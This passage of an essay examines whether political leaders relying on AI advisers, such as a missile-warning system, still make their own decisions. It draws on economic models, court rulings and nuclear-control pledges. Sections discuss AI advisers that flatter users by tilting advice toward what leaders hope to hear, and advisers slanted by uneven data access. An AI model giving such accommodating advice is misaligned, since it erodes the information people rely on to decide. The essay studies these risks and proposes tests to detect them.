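Recent experiments show that those two things may be hard to keep apart. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people judged 18 moral dilemmas, and AI recommendations with reasoning influenced them about as much as social pressure from other people did. Recommendations without reasoning had less effect. The study suggests that participants worked the AI's arguments into their own thinking, which would be close to what Hills wants, but also that the reasoning made the AI seem more human. If that was the main cause of the influence, people were yielding to social pressure rather than gaining understanding.

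Other results make it doubtful that people's opinion of an AI adviser predicts its influence on them. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when the advice was the same. They were especially wary of AI advice based on utilitarian principles, which can recommend harming some people for the greater good. By contrast, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants who discussed a charitable donation with an adviser rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet those who talked to the AI made much the same donations as those who talked to a human or to nobody. Whether a leader claims to trust the system is therefore weak evidence of how much it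 affects their decisions.

### Advice that the leader would like to hear

Participants in the study by Maier and colleagues also judged the AI more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. This matters for the service conception because an adviser can know a great deal and still not use that knowledge to help leaders act on the reasons that apply to them, let alone those that apply to citizens.

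*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises about a fact that affects what that person should do. The AI is designed to be accurate but also to make the person feel well off, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

People who underestimate this incentive mistake the accommodation for information, so their political preferences distort their beliefs about the facts. More surprisingly, even people who know exactly what the AI is doing learn less than they would from a straightforward adviser. They can allow for the predictable tilt, but the AI's messages now respond less to the facts.

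The missile adviser can illustrate this with some invented numbers. Suppose the leader hopes that the movement is an exercise, and that attacks and exercises are equally common. The original adviser reports "exercise" in 90% of exercises and 10% of attacks. An accommodating version reports "exercise" in 95% of exercises and 50% of attacks. A leader who hears "exercise" from the accommodating version, and knows these figures, can work out that

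P(exercise | report of "exercise") = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

A naive leader still believes the 90% that the original adviser's report would have justified. A sophisticated leader correctly believes 66%, but cannot recover the lost information by reasoning, because the accommodating adviser gives the same report in half of the attacks and nearly all of the exercises. Over 100 movements, a leader who followed the accommodating adviser would miss 25 attacks instead of five.

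Egorov and Sonin also find that sophistication can make communication worse, even as it helps people interpret what they hear. Being well informed helps more, because the AI gives better-informed people more informative and less slanted advice. Leaders therefore have a reason to keep good human analysts and to let the adviser see what they have found.

In the model, flattery does the most damage when people's hopes differ from their expectations. The leader in the missile example is in this position, expecting an attack and presumably hoping for an exercise. The adviser's verdict of "exercise" is the reassurance that an accommodating system would offer.

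The distinction between hopes and expectations also suggests a test. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a person's stated preferences and stated beliefs independently can reveal how responsive the AI is to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts. A government could give the adviser the same satellite pictures four times, presenting the leader as hoping for an exercise or wanting a reason to strike, and in each case as expecting either an exercise or an attack. Because the pictures stay the same, an answer that followed the leader's hopes would reveal the tilt. This is useful for rare crises because the government need not know what the missiles were really doing.

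A model cannot show how large the effect is in practice, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) experiment, a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarised on average. The proposed explanation is that sycophancy did push people apart, but the AI also raised considerations they would otherwise have neglected. Participants became more certain after the conversation, which suggests they found it informative, although they may only have spent longer thinking. Only six of 249 experts had predicted this combination. The result is compatible with Egorov and Sonin's model, in which people learn less from an accommodating adviser than from a straightforward one but may still learn more than they would alone.

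An adviser that does not flatter the leader may still give weight to the wrong reasons. It could be honest with the leader and still count a strike's effect on the next election, because the leader cares about winning. That would serve the leader's interests, but the decision should depend on the citizens' reasons and, on most moral views, those of the people at the base as well. A leader who asked only for "the best option" might never notice that the adviser had taken the election into account.

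A distortion can occur without anyone intending it. Stanford APARC describes an experiment by Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki in which five AI models from three companies overwhelmingly directed Japanese voters with left-leaning policy views to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this largely to the information the models could access, and not only to their training. An adviser on war could acquire a similar slant if one ministry gave it access to all its papers and another withheld its own. A government that tested only for flattery would miss this kind of slant, because the adviser would give the same skewed answer whatever the leader hoped to hear.

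## When a leader who follows advice is still the one deciding

A president who signs an order to stand down may have made that decision, or may only have signed what an adviser had in effect decided. The signature looks the same either way. Economists and judges have had to tell such cases apart, mostly without considering machines.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over directors whom they hardly control. The president of a country has real authority over only a few of the decisions that the executive branch makes. On this account, when people with formal authority lack real authority, it is mainly because others know more than they do.

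The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes projects. The projects look alike to anyone who has not investigated them, and at least one would be very harmful. By making an effort, the principal finds out what every project would bring with probability E, and the agent finds out with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she is not, picking one herself would be too risky, so she approves whatever the agent proposes, as long as she expects some good from it. The agent then has real authority. This happens when the agent is informed and the principal is not, which has probability

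(1 − E) × e

Suppose a busy leader learns enough to act on her own in one case in ten (E = 0.1) and her adviser learns enough in nine cases in ten (e = 0.9). The adviser then has real authority in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. The leader decides on her own knowledge in 10%, and in the other 9% neither knows enough to act.

How much she loses by approving depends on how far their interests agree. Let the project she would choose if informed be worth 100 to her, and let α be the share of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected gain is

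E × 100 + (1 − E) × e × α × 100

If she gave the agent the final say instead, an informed agent would pick his favourite even when she knew better. She would get her own favourite only when she was informed and he was not. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Agreement of interests (α) | Value to her of approving a proposal | Expected gain if she keeps the final say | Expected gain if she gives it up | Value of the final say |
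|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 74.8 | 73 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 26.2 | 19 | 7.2 |
| −0.5 | −50 (so she refuses) | 10 | −44 | 54 |

In the first three rows, the final say is worth E × e × (1 − α) × 100. It matters only when the leader and the adviser are both informed and want different things. With these numbers, both are informed in just 9% of cases, so keeping a veto may change little.

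The last row goes beyond the main model, in which α is always positive. If the proposals the agent favours do the principal more harm than good on average, she should refuse them all even when she is uninformed, and her right to refuse is very valuable. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that an uninformed principal can sometimes use her formal authority to get information, by withholding approval until the agent shows, in a way she can verify, that the proposal is not harmful.

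The 81% also doesn't measure how often the leader gets the wrong result. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that she and the adviser would favour the same project. If α is 80%, she approves the project she would have chosen anyway in about 65% of all cases, and a different one in about 16%.

When the adviser is better, the leader gains less from learning about the question herself. In the model, her gain from becoming informed is (1 − αe) × 100. With α at 0.8, this is 60 if the adviser is informed half the time (e = 0.5) and 28 if the adviser is informed 90% of the time (e = 0.9). A leader who responds by studying less will have fewer occasions to use her right to overrule. Urgency has a similar effect. When a project will soon lose its value, a principal does best to approve it after a cursory look or none at all.

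With human agents, there is a reason for the principal to hold back, because people put less effort into proposals that a well-informed superior is likely to overrule. An AI adviser presumably does not lose heart in this way, so a leader who leaves every question to it cannot plead that she was encouraging its initiative. (Her human analysts may still lose heart if she always prefers the machine.)

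Counting how often a principal overrules an agent can understate her real authority, because agents who expect a refusal may not make the proposal at all. She may also know exactly what a proposal contains and let it pass because the matter is minor. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this forbearance from rubber-stamping, although a record of approvals would look the same in both cases.

### What two courts looked for

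In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted planning permission to extract minerals from good farmland. The law gave the decision on its appeal to the housing minister. He refused under a policy of not releasing such land for mineral working if the agriculture minister objected, and the judge quashed the refusal. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions* uses the case to illustrate the principle that whoever holds a power must consider the issue for themselves. The housing minister could have asked for his colleague's opinion and given it great weight, but he should not have decided in advance that an objection would settle the matter.

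The US Supreme Court considered a similar relationship in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, ran an irrigation project in Oregon and California. The Fish and Wildlife Service advised that the project was likely to endanger two species of fish unless the Bureau kept more water in certain reservoirs. Ranchers who stood to lose water sued the Service. The government replied that the Service had only given an opinion and that the Bureau made the decision.

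The Court disagreed and called the opinion's effect "virtually determinative". The Bureau was technically free to ignore the opinion, but it would have had to explain why, and its staff would have risked heavy penalties if the project then harmed the fish. The Court therefore considered the consequences of rejecting the advice. It was deciding whether the ranchers could sue over the opinion, and it did not find that the Bureau had unlawfully handed its decision to another body. One body can therefore have the legal power to make a decision that another body largely determines.

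A leader could pass both courts' tests and still have little real authority. Such a leader might have no policy of following the adviser, face no penalty for refusing, and think about each verdict, but never know enough to object. In the economic model, this leader is the principal who approves 81% of the time.

English courts have been more flexible about leaders deciding in advance to follow an adviser than Lavender, which might seem to forbid it. In *Regina v Secretary of State for the Environment ex parte North Tyneside* (1990), a minister had to calculate population-based grants to local councils. The court allowed him to adopt the Registrar General's population estimates without working out the figures himself.

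*Audit Commission for England and Wales v Ealing London Borough Council* (2005) was a harder case. The Audit Commission, which rated English councils, had a rule that a council with no stars for social care could not rate higher than "weak" overall. A separate inspectorate awarded the stars. Ealing had enough points for "good", but the inspectorate gave it no stars, partly because it doubted the council's capacity to improve, so Ealing's rating fell two grades. A High Court judge ruled for Ealing and, according to Community Care, called the downgrade "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision".

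The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. According to Cirell and Bennett (2005), in *Curtain falls on Ealing review*, the court reasoned that the commission must have known how the inspectorate weighed different factors and been content to adopt those weightings as its own. They object that the commission had never argued this. (Cirell had advised Ealing, so he was not neutral.) Even so, the court's reasoning suggests that people can still be the ones deciding when they apply someone else's judgement automatically, if they know what goes into it and accept it.

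The missile adviser's classification of a movement is like the Registrar General's estimate, since both are factual findings from specialised sources. A recommendation to raise the alert is more like the Ealing rating, because it depends on how the source weighs different considerations. Unlike the commission, which could read the inspectorate's scheme, a leader cannot read a neural network's parameters to learn how it weighs them. The leader therefore cannot truly be said to have adopted the adviser's weightings, unless the adviser stated them separately and reliably kept to them.

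In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, applies these principles to automated decisions. He suggests that officials may lawfully use such systems if they can show that their oversight was meaningful rather than token, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. The competence requirement is awkward when the adviser has better judgment than the leader, since a leader who often changed the adviser's classifications would usually make them worse. But a leader who is not competent to reclassify a missile movement can still be competent to decide that a 10% risk of attack is too high to stand down.

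Courts rarely review decisions about war, so these cases are more useful for analysing a leader's position than for predicting what a judge would do.

### AI in the 2025 spending review

Dunn reports that the British government used AI to analyse departments' bids for the June 2025 spending review, which set their budgets. He concludes that software made abroad now helps decide how much Britain spends on schools, hospitals and border control. This conclusion goes further than the fact he reports, because "analysing" a bid could mean summarising it, checking its arithmetic or ranking it against others. A summary leaves ministers much more to decide than a ranking does, though it can still omit a point that would have changed their minds.

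The main issue would be whether the Chancellor or her officials had a rule of funding whatever the analysis favoured (the Lavender test) or faced a penalty for departing from the analysis (the Bennett test). Dunn reports neither, so there is no good evidence that the software made the decisions in either court's sense. The rulings apply only by analogy, since a spending review is largely a negotiation within government and parliament votes on the money separately.

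The economic model is a reason to look at how much ministers knew without the software. Dunn describes spending reviews as battles between cabinet ministers. Each minister knows their own department's bid and has good reason to complain if the analysis treats it badly. The Treasury therefore probably heard about serious mistakes in the analysis of the largest bids, but smaller bids may have had nobody to defend them.

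Counting how often ministers reject the software's advice could overstate their control. In an invented example, software sorts 1,000 bids and marks 100 for ministers to discuss, and they reject its recommendation on 40 of those. If they accept its treatment of the other 900 without looking, they have overruled it on 40% of the bids they discussed but only 4% of all bids. To establish who had real authority, the Treasury would have to disclose how many bids people read for themselves and what happened when they disagreed with the analysis.

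The review also allocated £2 billion of new funding to AI. Nobody has shown that the software favoured AI bids, but a careful principal would not simply assume that α was close to 1 on this subject. If the software had favoured them, officials would have needed their own view of the bids to notice.

### Human control of nuclear launches

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for such control. These were political declarations, not treaties. As of October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still refer only to assurances from several nations, and doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent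 for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

The pledges mainly protect formal authority. A president who had resolved to launch whenever the adviser reported an attack would still be a human giving the order, but would be doing what the housing minister did in Lavender. The Bureau's staff felt unable to refuse because they feared prosecution, but a president could feel the same way just from believing that the country's missiles will be destroyed in ten minutes. The model's result about urgency applies here too, since a president with a few minutes can hardly learn what a system has gathered over several hours.

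The 2022 pledge covers actions critical to *informing* a decision about nuclear use as well as executing it, while the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI adviser that interpreted the warning data would be compatible with the 2024 wording, however much the president relied on it. The 2022 wording would require humans to be involved in the interpretation too, though a duty officer who only read out the system's conclusion would add little. Neither covers the earlier choices that can lead to a launch, such as whether to raise the alert in the missile example.

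The right to refuse is still far more valuable here than in ordinary administration. A mistaken launch would be so terrible that a president could sensibly refuse by default, much like the principal in the last row of the table. The president could also require proof that staff can check, such as radar and satellite systems detecting the missiles independently. This takes no special skill at judging the adviser's verdict. Refusing without such proof is risky if the attack is real, especially for a state whose forces might not survive a first strike. Such a state may therefore be the most tempted to do without the human check.

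The check is also only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Rendall and colleagues warn that adversaries can manipulate advanced AI systems, and that leaders who fail to recognise the systems' limitations may rely on them too heavily in a crisis. If a president's supposedly independent sources had all passed through the same AI system, the president would be checking that system's advice against its own output.

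### Tests of who is deciding

Those who think a leader can properly exercise authority by following a better adviser usually say that the leader decides by choosing the adviser. This follows Raz's view that people who choose their own guide remain self-reliant. This test correctly distinguishes a president who compared three systems before trusting one from a president who uses whatever the defence ministry installed. But it also implies that a king who appointed a capable regent 20 years ago and has taken no part in government since is still the one deciding, which is wrong. Democratic critics reject the test as insufficient for much the same reason, since voters elect a president to govern and not merely to appoint someone who will.

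Another test is whether the leader sets the ends. This fits the view of Erman and Furendal, who would let AI handle defined tasks but not set society's goals, and the view that leaders may defer on facts but not on values. A leader who decides how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, and asks only for probabilities, has decided much more than one who asks for the best option. However, an end can be so vague that setting it decides little. A leader who told an adviser only to "keep the country safe" would leave the adviser to decide how many foreign lives that safety was worth. The test also gives the wrong result for judges, who plainly decide offenders' sentences even though parliament sets the purposes of sentencing.

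The nuclear pledges rely on a person's ability to refuse. Sales's requirements include this ability, and most democratic critics would treat it as a minimum. As a test of who is deciding, it correctly distinguishes a president who can stop a launch from a system that nobody can stop. But under this test the uninformed principal counts as deciding even when she has no knowledge on which to refuse, unless one adds, as Sales does, that she must be competent to change the decision. The test also wrongly excludes a ship's captain who sets the guns to fire automatically at incoming missiles. The captain has no time to refuse any particular shot, but may have decided very carefully when the guns should fire.

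A government may be free to reject any of an adviser's recommendations and still be unable to stop relying on the adviser, because it has too few analysts left to manage without it. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, called contingent delegation, in which a principal can take back a decision only with difficulty and does so only when the agent's choice is bad enough to justify it. Impeaching a president is one of their examples. By this reasoning, every analyst a government dismisses makes the adviser harder to abandon, and so raises the amount of error the government will tolerate.

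Raz's defenders should accept the test of whether a leader can stop relying on an adviser, since his hiker stops trusting her compass when she finds a magnet in her pack. Lazar's comparison of authorisation with consent supports a version of this test for citizens, who must also be able to withdraw their authorisation. But being able to drop an adviser next month gives a leader no control over an order signed unread tonight. And a small state that depends entirely on an ally's satellites, and can't expect to replace them, can still decide for itself how to respond to what they show.

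The test of whether a leader answers for the result is the closest to Darwall's and Adams's accounts of authority, and many democratic critics would accept it as part of the answer. It gives the right result for a prime minister who accepts a mistaken verdict on the missiles. On Owens's account of advice, she cannot send bereaved families to the adviser to complain, so the order was hers. But ministers sometimes resign over the mistakes of officials they have never met, and a dictator who answers to nobody still decides. Legal reasoning also often runs the other way, from control to liability. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for making liability reflect real authority, so that a parent company would be more liable if it had few subsidiaries to supervise. If people should answer for decisions because they controlled them, having to answer is not enough to show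 that they had control.

Viehoff (2025), in the draft paper *Authority and Control*, addresses control more directly, treating authority as a tool for controlling what another person does. On this account, a directive controls someone's action only if that person would do as directed, because of the directive, across a range of circumstances. Control can be strong or weak, depending on how much it would take for the person to stop complying, and wide or narrow, depending on which directives they would follow.

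Viehoff does not count advice or persuasion as authority, but his conditions for control still help show how much control an adviser has. A leader who agrees with the adviser every time may have reached every conclusion independently, in which case the adviser controls nothing. Another may have the same record because she would have approved anything the adviser recommended. A third might accept any verdict about what the missiles are doing but follow no recommendation to launch, which gives the adviser strong control over a narrow question. Control can also work through other people who treat a directive as settling the matter and put pressure on whoever has to act. An adviser could gain this kind of influence if parliament treated its verdicts as final and threatened to remove any leader who departed from them.

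A leader and her adviser can both control an order, because it can depend on both of them. Suppose the leader requires 85% confidence before standing down, and stands down because the adviser reports a 90% chance of an exercise rather than an attack. If the adviser had reported 80%, she would have raised the alert. But she would also have raised it at 90% if she had thought a missed attack ten times as bad as a false alarm, since she would then have required about 91%. She is still deciding, even if she accepts every probability she receives, because her order depends on how she weighs the two errors. If her order would have been the same whatever she knew or cared about, she would be signing it without deciding anything.

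This test gives the right answer about both the king and the ship's captain, and defenders of deference and many of their democratic critics could accept it. But the dependence it requires comes in degrees, and the test doesn't specify how much is enough. A single decision also doesn't show what the leader would have done in other circumstances. A government could get some evidence from drills, by planting a false verdict that conflicts with a fact only the leader has, or by keeping the verdict the same and changing how many people a mistake would kill. If the leader's orders never changed, the adviser would be deciding more than the constitution allowed.
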